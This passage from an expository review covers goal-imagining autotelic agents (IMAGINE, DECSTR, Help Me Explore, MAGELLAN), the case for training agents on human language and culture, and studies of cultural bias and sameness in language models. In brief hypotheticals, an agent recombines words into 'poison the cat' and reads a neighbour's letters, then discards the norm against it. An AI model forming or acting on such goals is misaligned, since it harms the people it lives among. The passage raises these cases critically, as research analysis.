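The furniture goals were understandable, though nobody had intended them. In Playground, attempting them only used up practice time. Whether they are worth having depends on how quickly an agent gives up on them and what damage it might do before then. An experiment in a world where nothing can go wrong cannot measure that damage.

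### How good the imagination has to be

Colas and colleagues compared word-swapping with four other ways of producing goals. All four produced goals at the same pace as word-swapping, so the agents differed in what they imagined, not in how early they started. The table lists each method's coverage and precision beside its results.

| Source of imagined goals | Coverage | Precision | Success on held-out goals, compared with no imagination |
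|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swapping | 87.5% | 41% | Better |
| Word-swapping with a random half removed | 44% | About the same | Better |
| Word-swapping plus a random string of words for each unachievable goal | 87.5% | About 26% | No significant difference |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | Better, on a par with word-swapping |
| Random strings of known words | Near 0 | Near 0 | No significant difference |

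(The 26 per cent follows from the counts in the supplement: 56 achievable goals among 56 plus twice 80.)

Halving the coverage hurt performance surprisingly little. There was no significant difference in success between the plant goals these agents had imagined and those they had not, and both scores were well above those of agents without imagination. Practice at growing trees evidently helps with growing cactuses, so an agent doesn't need to think of every goal to benefit.

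Lower precision did more harm. When half-random strings diluted the imagined goals, the advantage over agents without imagination was no longer detectable. With ten runs per condition, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the large one had disappeared. These agents, and those that imagined only random strings, also interacted less with the objects in the partner's own goals than agents without imagination did. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the episodes the agents spent on nonsense goals instead of something else.

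This result is limited evidence about sensible but impossible goals like "grow red lamp", because the added goals were strings of random words. Of the 136 goals that word-swapping produces, 80 are impossible, mostly of the sensible kind, yet it still matched the oracle. The experiment shows that an agent can tolerate a fair number of bad goals, but that roughly doubling that number with gibberish hurts its performance.

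The random strings also served as a control. Adding noise to a neural network's training sometimes improves its performance on new cases, whatever the noise contains, and imagined goals might have helped in the same way. But random sentences did not help, and neither did random numbers in place of an encoded goal, so the content of the imagined goals must have mattered.

All the methods led the agents to interact more with the objects in the held-out goals, and the oracle had the largest effect. Agents with half the coverage explored more than those using ordinary word-swapping, which surprised the researchers and a reviewer. Colas and colleagues suggest that agents with fewer goals could practise each one more and master it better. They take this as an argument for choosing goals by learning progress.

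### A partner who is rarely there

No parent is as attentive as the partner in the main experiments, so Colas and colleagues tested four conditions in which the partner did less, with five runs of each. They compared the results with those of agents that had a full-time partner and no imagination.

Imaginative agents did about as well on the held-out goals as that yardstick when the partner was present in a random 10 per cent of episodes. They did significantly better when the partner attended only the first 10 per cent. In the two remaining conditions, the partner gave one true description and one false one, labelled as such, after either every episode or half of them, and the imaginative agents again matched the yardstick.

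These results suggest that an agent can get by on a small number of descriptions, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that real people could do the partner's job. Colas and colleagues compare the partner, who is present early and then absent, to a parent whose child needs less attention with age. But an agent whose partner leaves after a tenth of the training spends the rest of it deciding alone what its sentences mean. In Playground this did no harm because the early descriptions were complete and always correct. The researchers never tested a partner who makes mistakes, and a mistake learned in the first tenth could have become entrenched over the rest of the training.

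The experiments took place in a very small world, with three objects in a scene and three verbs in the language. The meta-review of the paper by Colas and colleagues called it a thorough investigation of a simple task, which seems fair. One reviewer asked for a real-world case in which a person can describe what an agent has done but can't say whether it has reached its goal. Another doubted that the method would extend to other settings and wondered whether each would need its own grammar. A third wanted to see it tested in BabyAI, an existing environment for agents that follow instructions, before recommending that anyone use it. On the first point, Colas and colleagues argue that describing an outcome afterwards is easier than giving instructions beforehand, especially when nobody knows yet what the agent can do, though no person described outcomes in these experiments.

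Sigaud and colleagues, including two of IMAGINE's creators, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, later assessed the agent. They note that it learns sentences built on fixed patterns and so cannot count as fully proficient in language. They add that its partner only describes and never makes requests, so nobody has shown that the agent would follow an instruction. They also judge its language to be "more indexical than symbolic", meaning that each word is tied to things in the agent's experience, as a label is, but the words do not get meaning from one another. Such an agent cannot infer from the word "lamp" that lamps are manufactured and so do not grow.

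### Weeding out goals that make no sense

In their supplement, Colas and colleagues propose a filter that drops any sentence on which several success tests disagree. They expected it to make goal imagination drastically more efficient, but the gain may be smaller, at least in Playground. Their oracle, which amounts to a perfect filter, did no better on the held-out goals than unfiltered word-swapping. A filter should matter more where the imagination is worse, as in the low-precision condition.

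Nobody seems to have tried the idea on imagined goals since. The closest work concerns reward models for chatbots, networks trained to predict how much people would like a given response. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains several such models on different portions of the data or from different random starts, and treats a high standard deviation in their scores as a sign that a response is unlike anything in the training data. The supplement relies on the same principle. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives it some support, finding that 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar material disagreed on unfamiliar material, as the filter would need them to. But models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so they could agree and all be wrong. Several copies of IMAGINE's test would have no pretraining in common, but they would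 all have learned from one partner's sentences, so a gap in those sentences would affect every copy.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether a reward model gives a recording of a robot the same score when the same goal is phrased in different ways. The robot's behaviour is identical each time, so any difference in score must come from the wording. IMAGINE has a small case of this problem, since it treats "go left top" and "go top left" as different goals.

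Other researchers check a model's output against something outside the model. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one program writes questions for another to answer by searching, and invalid questions hinder the training. The system therefore keeps a question only if the solver can answer it from the documents the writer had found, a check that the paper calls more credible than a majority vote. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations for a similar purpose. It asks a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to judge whether a robot has finished a task. With an ordinary instruction, the model often reported success too early. The method used three expert demonstrations to search for a better instruction, and the one it found eliminated the false reports of success. Some of the instructions it discovered describe visual patterns that are not really in the scene,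 so they are harder for people to understand even though they test more accurately for what people wanted.

The supplement's other suggestion, choosing goals by learning progress, was properly tested in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), which used Little-Zoo, a text-based descendant of Playground. A goal in Little-Zoo consists of an instruction and the objects in the scene. Gaven, Carta and colleagues gave a small language model 25,000 goals to practise, 80 per cent of which were impossible. Some lacked water or the object mentioned in the instruction, and others asked the agent to grow a desk.

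Measuring progress on every goal separately would take far too long, so the agent learns to predict it. A copy of the language model reads a goal and estimates the probability that the agent will achieve it. The system keeps old versions of this estimator and takes the difference between the old and current estimates as the learning progress, which determines how often the agent practises the goal. Because the estimator reads the goal as text, what it learns from one impossible goal carries over to others like it. Over eight runs of 500,000 episodes each, this was the only method without expert help that reached 90 per cent success in every category of achievable goal. The estimator's internal representation of the goals separated the impossible ones from the rest and grouped them by what was missing.

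Even with the filter, a fifth of the agent's choices remain random by design, so at least about 16 per cent of its practice goes to impossible goals. The filter can also misclassify a hard goal as impossible. In a variant of the system that never learned to grow carnivores, the longest task in the game, the estimator grouped those goals with the impossible ones. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

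Another difference is that Little-Zoo's designers supply both the goals and the rules for judging success, while IMAGINE has to rely on a test it learned itself. If that test correctly shows that lamps and doors never grow, the agent will make no progress on them and a filter of this type will leave them aside. If the test starts counting something else as growth, the agent's success rate on "grow red lamp" will rise, and the filter will make it practice on lamps again.

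## DECSTR: an agent that has goals before it has words

IMAGINE's agent gets its first goals from a partner's sentences, but infants reach for toys and push things around long before they can follow a sentence. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) introduces DECSTR, an agent that learns in the same order as infants. It first practises alone with goals that contain no words, then learns which sentences go with which goals.

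### Nine relations between three blocks

DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm at a table with a red, a green and a blue block. It can move the gripper and open or close the fingers. The agent receives the positions and speeds of the blocks, along with the output of two built-in detectors. One detects whether two blocks are "close", and the other whether one block is "above" another.

DECSTR describes any scene of three blocks with nine yes-or-no facts. Three are about whether each pair of blocks is close together. The other six are about whether one block is above another, with two per pair because the order matters. If the blue block sits on the red one and the green block lies far away, "red and blue are close" and "blue is above red" are true and the other seven are false.

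Nine such facts can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways, but most combinations are impossible, such as red above green and green above red at once. Only 35 are physically reachable. In eight of them, all the blocks lie on the table; in 21, one block rests on one or both of the others; and in six, the blocks form a tower of three.

A goal for DECSTR is a complete set of nine values, and the agent earns its reward only when all nine match the scene. Unlike IMAGINE, DECSTR is given its success test, which the detectors provide. Akakzia and colleagues argue that choosing relations requires less of a designer than writing a list of goals with a reward for each, because the designer needn't know which combinations are possible.

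The two relations come from the psychologist Jean Mandler's work on infants. Akakzia (2022) explains the reasoning at more length in the doctoral thesis *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*. In Mandler's account, infants attend to things that move and touch, and reduce what they see to simple spatial notions. A caregiver's hand reaching for a toy becomes "hand away from toy", then "hand touching toy". Words come later and refine these notions. The researchers supplied DECSTR's relations, so it does not form them as infants do.

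### Finding out what is possible

At first the agent doesn't know which of the 512 combinations are possible, so it picks its first goal at random from all of them and starts moving the arm. It stores whatever arrangement the blocks are in at the end of each episode, and from then on it picks goals only from that store. This rules out impossible goals like "grow red lamp", but also any goal the agent hasn't already reached.

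DECSTR chooses among these goals by learning progress. It sorts the known arrangements into five groups by when it discovered them, because easy arrangements tend to turn up early. In a tenth of its episodes it tests itself. For each group i it computes a competence C_i, which is its recent success rate, and its learning progress LP_i over the latest 1,800 self-tests. The probability of practising a group is

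P_i = (1 − C_i) · |LP_i| / Σ_j (1 − C_j) · |LP_j|

Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent on one group and from 88 to 90 per cent on another. The first gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the second 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so the agent practises the first group thirty times as often. Because the weight uses the absolute value of the change in success rate, the agent also returns to skills it is losing.

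At this stage, a simulated partner helps the agent without using words. Once the agent has practised alone for a while, the partner begins to set up the scene, with a stack of two blocks in 21 per cent of episodes and a stack of three in 9 per cent. In half of the episodes it also puts a block in the gripper. By then the agent has apparently come across all 35 arrangements by itself, so the partner mainly makes the difficult ones easier to practise. With this help, DECSTR mastered all 35, reaching an average success rate of 95 per cent after about 1.24 million episodes. Agents without it did significantly worse.

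### One sentence, many arrangements

The agent encounters language only after this training. It pursues its own goals while the partner describes one change in each episode, choosing from 102 sentences such as "put red above green" or "put blue far_from red". Each sentence describes one relation that has become true or false. The researchers collected 5,000 examples, each containing the starting arrangement, the sentence and the final arrangement.

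They used these to train a language-conditioned goal generator. It is a variational autoencoder, like the network RIG used to make up pictures, but it produces sets of nine relations and also takes the starting arrangement and the sentence as inputs. To turn a sentence into a goal, the program draws a random code, and the network converts it into an arrangement that should fit the sentence. Different codes may give different arrangements for the same sentence. Training took about two minutes on one processor, whereas learning the skills had taken 24 processors about three days.

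On average, 16.7 final arrangements fit a given start and sentence, but the training examples contained only about a fifth of them. The generator produced most of the rest. Across five tests, 93 to 99 per cent of the arrangements it produced fitted the sentence, and 100 draws yielded 90 to 95 per cent of all the arrangements that fitted. Two of the tests used sentences that the researchers had left out of training, but these were easier than they sound because the partner has several phrasings for each relation, and training included other wordings of the same instructions. For example, "put green on_top_of red" was new, but the generator had been trained on "put green above red".

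If told to put a red block close to a green one, an agent trained directly on sentences would just push one toward the other. DECSTR can do that, build a pyramid, or make a pile with the green block in the middle. In the 2022 paper on language and culture, Colas and colleagues describe this as representing different possible futures and selecting one to pursue. If an attempt fails, the agent picks a different arrangement and tries again from wherever the blocks are. It can also combine instructions. For "and", it uses the arrangements that fit both sentences; for "or", those that fit either; and for "not", the known arrangements that do not fit the sentence.

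To test whether the intermediate relations helped, Akakzia and colleagues trained a comparison agent that used the 102 sentences directly as goals. It resembled IMAGINE, but had a perfect success test and did not imagine new goals.

| Measure | DECSTR | Sentences used directly as goals |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the first attempt | 89% | 76% |
| Success within five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Instructions carried out in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |
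| Different arrangements when given one instruction 50 times* | 17.1 | 4.2 |

(*Averaged over the instructions that the comparison agent could carry out.)

The comparison agent always managed to move blocks together or apart but consistently failed to stack them, so further attempts did not help it. It could not handle logical combinations of instructions at all, while DECSTR succeeded on them 74 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 94 per cent within five. The paper reports that the comparison agent trained for only 14,000 episodes, a tiny fraction of what DECSTR needed to learn its skills. Unless that figure is a misprint, the failure to stack may come partly from too little practice. DECSTR's advantage in variety doesn't depend on training time, since a policy that takes a sentence as its goal cannot choose among arrangements.

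The relations also matter because sentences describe relations like these. In another comparison, the researchers trained an agent whose goals were target coordinates for each block. It learned to place blocks faster than DECSTR, in about 0.71 million episodes, but the generator never learned to link the coordinates with words. The generator found at most 6 per cent of the matching arrangements, and none for the sentences left out of training.

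Variety is a drawback when the instruction comes from a person. Each of the partner's descriptions mentions one change and omits the rest, so the generator learns that anything else may change. A pyramid counts as a correct response to "put red close to green" because red and green end up close. Somebody who wanted the two blocks side by side, and the blue one left where it was, would probably disagree. The published scores measure whether an arrangement is compatible with the words, and nobody asked people which of the 16.7 they would have accepted.

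### A partner who proposes the next goal

DECSTR's partner can't use words to influence what the agent practises, because the words arrive after the practice is over. In *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022), the partner takes part during practice but uses no language, and instead gives the agent goals already expressed as relations. Sigaud and colleagues, who compare the two systems, credit DECSTR with some preliminary language learning and the newer system with none.

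The table now holds five blocks, which gives 30 relations and about a billion combinations, of which some 70,000 are reachable. No blocks are stacked at the start. The agent, GANGSTR, builds a graph as it goes along. Each point is an arrangement it has met, and each link records how often it succeeds in getting from one arrangement to another. It uses the graph to break a distant goal into steps.

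The partner has its own graph, in which two arrangements are neighbours if moving a single block turns one into the other, and a list of what the agent has achieved. Suppose the agent can build a tower of three but has never built one of four. The partner first proposes the tower of three. Once the agent has built it, the partner proposes the tower of four, which is one block away. Fumbling next to a tower of three may well put a block on top, whereas fumbling among five scattered blocks almost never produces a tower of four. If the agent fails, it remembers the pair of goals and practises them later without the partner.

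The partner rarely has to propose goals. Without any proposals, the agent never discovered towers of four or five. It came across two separate stacks of two, and a pyramid beside a stack, but could not learn to make them reliably until the partner began proposing them. Proposals in 0.1 per cent of episodes were enough to change this, and with 0.2 per cent the agent discovered every class of arrangement in the test and reached the top success rate. Proposals in 20 per cent of episodes made learning faster, and the partner ran out of things to propose after about 30 per cent of the training. The rehearsals were essential when proposals were scarce. At 0.2 per cent, agents that did not remember their failed goals struggled.

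Choosing goals by learning progress kept MAGELLAN's agent away from impossible goals, but it could not replace the partner. An agent that has mastered the tower of three makes no more progress on it and so stops practising it, even though the agent would have to start from that tower to find the tower of four.

Akakzia and colleagues conclude that the agent masters all possible arrangements with this little help, but they tested it on under 2 per cent of the 70,000. They drew their test goals from 11 classes of at most 120 arrangements each, chosen because people can easily describe them, for instance as a tower of two and a small pyramid. The results therefore show that the agent learned the arrangements people would be likely to ask for, but not how well it does on the rest.

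In the thesis, Akakzia revised the method so that the agent asks for help when its average learning progress is low. For this version, Akakzia also measured how much of two sets of arrangements the agents discovered: the partner's repertoire of 321 arrangements on the way to a tower of five, and a wider set of 12,666.

| Episodes guided by the partner | Success on test goals | Partner's 321 arrangements discovered | Wider set discovered |
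|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 87% | 66% | 19% |
| 7% | 93% | 97% | 20% |
| 52% | 92% | 99% | 21% |

The partner steered the agent very effectively toward what was in the partner's own repertoire but did much less to help it explore elsewhere. This is useful for anyone who wants self-set goals to stay near human interests, and it takes little effort from the partner. Letting the agent decide when to ask made little difference, since agents whose partners appeared about as often on a fixed schedule reached 91 or 92 per cent.

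Akakzia points out that this "little effort" still amounts to 1,200 episodes, or 0.5 per cent of the training, and that a human partner would have to specify every relation among the five blocks each time. The simulated partner also has a complete list of what the agent has done, which a person would not have. The thesis suggests using DECSTR's generator so that a person could say "build a pyramid" and leave the agent to work out the details, but neither version of Help Me Explore does this.

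### What a new word can add

Language can only select among the goals that DECSTR's designers made possible when they chose its relations, "close" and "above". If its partner starts saying "turn the red block over", DECSTR gains no new goal, because no combination of those relations distinguishes an upturned block from any other. Someone would have to add a relation, and the agent would have to practise again. IMAGINE, by contrast, gains a new goal and new words to swap when its partner describes something for the first time.

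DECSTR's goals therefore avoid the failures that IMAGINE's agents ran into. All 35 arrangements are possible and easy to describe to a person, and the detectors determine what counts as success, so the agent doesn't have to guess. But the people who built the detectors had to decide what the words mean. For example, they chose a number for how near two blocks must be to count as close. Akakzia notes that no amount of sensor data can determine this boundary, because it is a human convention.

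The thesis proposes that a person and an agent could agree on such boundaries by playing guessing games, an idea from the AI researcher Luc Steels. The person thinks of an arrangement and gives a hint, and the agent guesses the arrangement. If the guess is wrong, the person gives another hint. Over many rounds, the agent's idea of "close" should move toward the person's. Akakzia did not build this, and in the experiments with DECSTR and GANGSTR every partner was a program that used the same definition of "close" as the agent.

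## The case for raising agents in human language and culture

The partners in IMAGINE and DECSTR were short programs that could mention only what their designers had chosen in advance. In a 2022 paper on language and culture, Cédric Colas, Tristan Karch, Clément Moulin-Frier and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer argue that autotelic agents should instead develop amid human conversation, stories and books, as children do, and that the goals these agents invent will then reflect people's concepts, interests and norms. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no new experiments, so its argument rests on its premises and on results from other work.

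### From talk to inner speech

Vygotsky held that many abilities people think of as private begin in interaction with others. A child first does something with another person's help, through speech, and later does it alone, a change known as internalization. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting, which children first do aloud with someone guiding them and, after enough practice, do in their heads without a guide.

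Caretakers encourage children, direct their attention, explain things and suggest what to do next, and they fit this help to what the child is trying to do. Children then start to give themselves the same sort of help aloud. A child doing a jigsaw might mutter "corners first" to herself. Psychologists call this private speech, and over time it gets shorter and quieter until it becomes inner speech. By then, on Vygotsky's account, the child has built a model of the helpful adult and can consult it when the adult is away. Colas and colleagues cite some evidence that private and inner speech are useful. Private speech helps children control themselves and reason through hard tasks, and adults seem to navigate less well when a speaking task occupies their inner speech.

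Roboticists took up these ideas in the late 1990s. Dautenhahn and Billard contrasted Vygotsky with Jean Piaget, the psychologist who emphasized what children learn by acting on the physical world. Most autotelic agents have followed Piaget. RIG's robot arm, for example, gets its goals only from what its own camera has recorded. Colas and colleagues write that AI researchers seemed to have lost track of the Vygotskian work in the decade before their paper.

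Kovač and colleagues, some of whom come from the same research group, point out that a child has to enter a culture that already exists, whereas many experiments put several agents together and watch what conventions they develop among themselves. They think a system able to discover relevant new problems would have to learn people's values and how people see the world. They built a set of small grid worlds with scripted characters for studying the social skills involved.

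### The argument in steps

The case that Colas and colleagues make comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. People develop some of their highest abilities by internalizing their talk with others.
2. Language has a structure that lets people build new ideas out of old words. It also carries content, the concepts, interests and norms that earlier generations handed down.
3. Artificial agents can take in both. Training on language changes how an agent represents the world, and an agent can learn to produce the kind of language its partners produce.
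4. Agents that do this will therefore invent more varied and more abstract goals than physical experience alone would give them, and will pick up people's norms and values as they go.

The claim about people is open to dispute. Colas and colleagues draw on three philosophers to explain what language might do for a mind. Daniel Dennett compares learning a language to installing new software on the brain. Peter Carruthers suggests that inner speech lets separate parts of the mind pass information to one another. Andy Clark thinks that language doesn't change the brain's basic workings but turns hard problems into ones the brain can already solve. AI researchers don't have to choose between these views, because they could build what each one describes.

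The claim about machines has better support. Language can draw an agent's attention to features such as colour, and it can also help the agent explore. An agent that looks for novelty in its raw sensations can get stuck watching leaves blow in the wind, because every instant looks new. A description such as "leaves moving" soon stops being new, so an agent that looks for novelty in descriptions can move on.

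### Four kinds of internalized speech

An agent that has learned to use language may still depend on someone else to supply the sentences. To become independent, it has to generate them itself. Colas and colleagues found four kinds of system that do this.

- *Trajectory captioners* describe what the agent has just done, as a watching parent might. A caption such as "you moved the red cup" gives hindsight relabeling a goal to work with when no partner is there to provide one.
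- *Plan generators* break a task into steps. One part of the agent produces a sentence such as "pick up the jug", and another part carries it out. Language helps here because it contains hints about procedure. Nobody knows what a gharble is, but "fry the gharble" still suggests peeling or cutting it, then using oil and a pan.
- *Explanation generators* produce reasons. In experiments on odd-one-out puzzles, training a system to explain as well as to answer helped it learn about causes and relations.
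- *Goal generators* produce things to attempt. The main example is IMAGINE, which swaps words between known goals.

In some of these systems, another part of the agent uses the sentences as input. In others, producing sentences serves only to improve the network's internal representations, and the agent could discard the sentences afterwards. The difference matters for supervising agents, because a person can read a goal only if the agent writes it down.

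Colas and colleagues also claim that an agent inherits cultural biases through its goal generator, even though nobody deliberately taught them. "Bias" here means a slant in what the agent notices, which may be useful or harmful. The partner's descriptions concern objects, their attributes and what one can do with them, so recombined descriptions concern the same things and reuse the partner's categories. An agent whose partner groups chairs and lamps as "furniture" will set itself goals about furniture, and one whose partner sorted objects by owner would presumably set itself goals about owners.

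### From shared words to shared values

Colas and colleagues expect exposure to language to bring "better alignment with human values, norms and customs". Their argument supports part of this claim. Words mark distinctions that people already draw, so people can usually read a goal made of those words, discuss it and object to it. A householder who can read an agent's list of goals, for example, can at least cross some out. Most of the goals IMAGINE invented were intelligible in this way.

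It doesn't follow in the same way that people would endorse an agent's goals, because people use the same words for what they want and what they dread. An agent that has heard "feed the cat" and "poison the rats" can put together "poison the cat". The words are familiar, the goal is achievable, and the agent might be able to tell perfectly well whether it has achieved it. Knowing people's norms isn't enough either, since a good confidence trickster knows very well what people value and expect, and uses that knowledge against them.

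For self-set goals to be endorsed as well as intelligible, the argument would need more premises:

- The talk that the agent learns from must either favour outcomes people want or make clear which ones they don't want. IMAGINE met this condition only because its designers programmed the partner to mention nothing else.
- Approval must survive recombination, which it fails to do in a case like "water the lamp".
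- The agent must give weight to approval when it chooses a goal. IMAGINE chooses at random, and other systems choose by learning progress, so an agent of either kind could learn a norm without its choices changing at all.
- The people whose talk shaped the agent must want much the same things as the people who live with the results.

Children don't seem to get all this from vocabulary. In the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory, as Kovač and colleagues summarize it, infants begin to understand at around nine months that they and a partner are working toward the same goal, and they begin to turn toward norms at around three years. If that is right, children are willing to share goals before they learn most of their words. Colas and colleagues write that exposure to culture alone might not be enough to make a truly autonomous social learner, and that designers may have to build in a disposition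 to form joint goals.

### Falsehoods, blind spots and a reply

Few researchers can give an agent years of human company. Colas and colleagues suggest large language models as a substitute, because these were trained on encyclopedias, forums, books and film subtitles, and call them "(imperfect) cultural models". An agent could ask one for creative goals, for a sequence of goals suited to its current abilities, or for advice when it gets stuck. Culture might be especially useful for goals that take years, because no single agent has time to find out which of them are feasible or worthwhile. Human societies also provide smaller rewards on the way to these goals, such as school grades.

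The paper includes two warnings about this plan. Language models repeat falsehoods and harmful biases, so an agent that relies on one could do harm and reinforce stereotypes. Culture also narrows what people think of trying. This often saves time, as when an agent that needs a knife looks in the kitchen. But culture can steer people away from good ideas too. In the paper's example, support for the Earth-centred model of astronomy greatly delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one.

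Colas and colleagues reply that an agent with a body need not take what it hears on trust. Adults teach children to think for themselves, and an autotelic agent can likewise run experiments to check its cultural model. The researchers want agents to be able to edit and extend that model based on experience, share the changes and negotiate them with others. They present this as a challenge for future research and don't describe a method.

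The reply works well for facts. If a model outputs the claim that cactuses need water every day, the agent can water one cactus daily and another monthly and see which survives. IMAGINE's agents found in a similar way that food doesn't make trees grow. Norms are harder to check this way. No experiment on a lamp will show that its owner doesn't want it wet, because the evidence is the owner's reaction. An agent that tested norms only by their physical results might even discard good ones. It could read a neighbour's letters, observe that nothing happened, and conclude that the rule against it was mistaken. The negotiation with others is therefore essential for norms, and it requires people who are present and willing to answer.

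### Whose values the models reflect

The plan also assumes that a language model fairly represents the culture around an agent. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The revised version covers models up to GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

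Researchers placed five language models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, using the same ten questions that place countries on it. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and gender equality. When told to answer as an average human being, all five models came out closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan.

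Telling a model to answer as someone born and living in a particular country helped with most countries. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43. For the three newest models, the instruction didn't help with 19 to 29 per cent of countries.

Newer models still show this pattern, though less strongly when the prompt names the country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries. It asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer, repeated every query ten times and placed the averages on the same kind of map. Its units differ from those of Tao and colleagues, so the distances are not comparable. When the prompt named no country, the models' average distance from the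 countries' real positions ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have given a smaller average error, 0.40. When the prompt named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24.

An agent that asks a model for worthwhile things to do in a kitchen will get the default answer unless its designer specifies whose kitchen it is. Even then, the answer may be biased. Three of the four models placed countries too far toward self-expression, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East or Southeast Asia.

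Daryani and colleagues also looked at change over time, using surveys from about 1999 to 2023. When the prompt gave no year, the models' picture of a country best matched a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models showed about half to two-thirds of the real movement. In six countries whose values had reversed direction, the models reproduced the reversal properly in only 4 of the 24 country-model combinations. A cultural model of this kind therefore gives a slightly outdated picture of a society, which is a particular problem for changing norms, since people often argue about those.

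How the designer phrases the question matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 combinations of language and country. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a model's answer was from the distribution of answers people in that country gave.

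| What the prompt asked of GPT-5.4 | Gap from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Answer, knowing that the user is from the country | 0.336 |
| Answer as if you were a person from the country | 0.313 |
| Predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.270 |

Without any mention of a country, the gap was about 0.34. Prediction was also the best phrasing for Gemini and Qwen, while the three phrasings did about equally well for Claude. The models did well on religion and gender roles but struggled with questions about democracy and trust in institutions. Some gap is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match everyone in a population that disagrees. Still, the ordering of the phrasings suggests that a model can predict a people's values more accurately than it expresses them when answering as one of those people. If this carries over to goals, a designer would do better to have an agent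 predict what the local people would want than decide what to do as one of them.

All three studies rely on questionnaire answers, which may be a poor guide to behaviour. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews the evidence. One study it cites found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between the values models expressed and their own ratings of the corresponding actions. Another found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task. A third gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. In people, agreement with statements expressing a trait has a correlation of about −0.7 to −0.8 with agreement with statements expressing its opposite. In the models, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.81, which suggests that their answers reflect a habit of agreeing rather than a trait.

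Didenko and colleagues tried to avoid such problems with 224 short dilemmas in which both options are reasonable. The ranking of their twenty models stayed fairly stable across topics, languages and roles, such as giving advice, acting as an agent or choosing on someone's behalf, but the scores could shift by more than a fifth of the scale. So the values a model shows when it advises are at best a rough guide to the values it shows when it acts, which is the role it has in an autotelic agent.

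### How alike the models are

A culture contains many people with different ideas, and a cultural model should preserve some of that variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models lose most of it. They took 100 open-ended requests like those real users make and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models, with settings that encourage variety. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

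When a model answered the same request 50 times, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same company gave identical mottos for a social media page.

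Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a format, so they will look more alike whoever wrote them. A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison implied.

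The critics collected their own set of 750 time metaphors from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent of the metaphors compared time to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

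They also found that asking for the voice of a poet who avoids clichés, or telling the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, cut the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

When an agent gets its goals from a model, this sameness makes the goals easier to understand, since people will probably recognize a goal that most models would suggest. But many agents may end up practising the same few obvious things, and the unusual interests that a culture also contains may rarely come up.

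Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, then compared the average ratings with scores from language models and reward models. The models' scores matched the average less closely when people disagreed among themselves. An agent that relied on a model to decide whether a goal was worth pursuing would therefore get the least reliable judgments on contested goals, where it needs them most.

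### What happens when text goes round in a loop

An agent with inner speech feeds its own sentences back to itself, so a slight slant in one sentence can grow over many. Perez, Kovač and colleagues, including three of the four people who made the 2022 argument, studied this effect in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They passed texts along chains of language models, as in the party game where players whisper a message from one to the next. They started from 20 human-written texts and gave every model in a chain the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They tested six models of the time and ran five 50-step chains for every combination of text, instruction and model.

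They tracked four properties of the text: toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To detect drift, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its starting value,

final = I + s × initial

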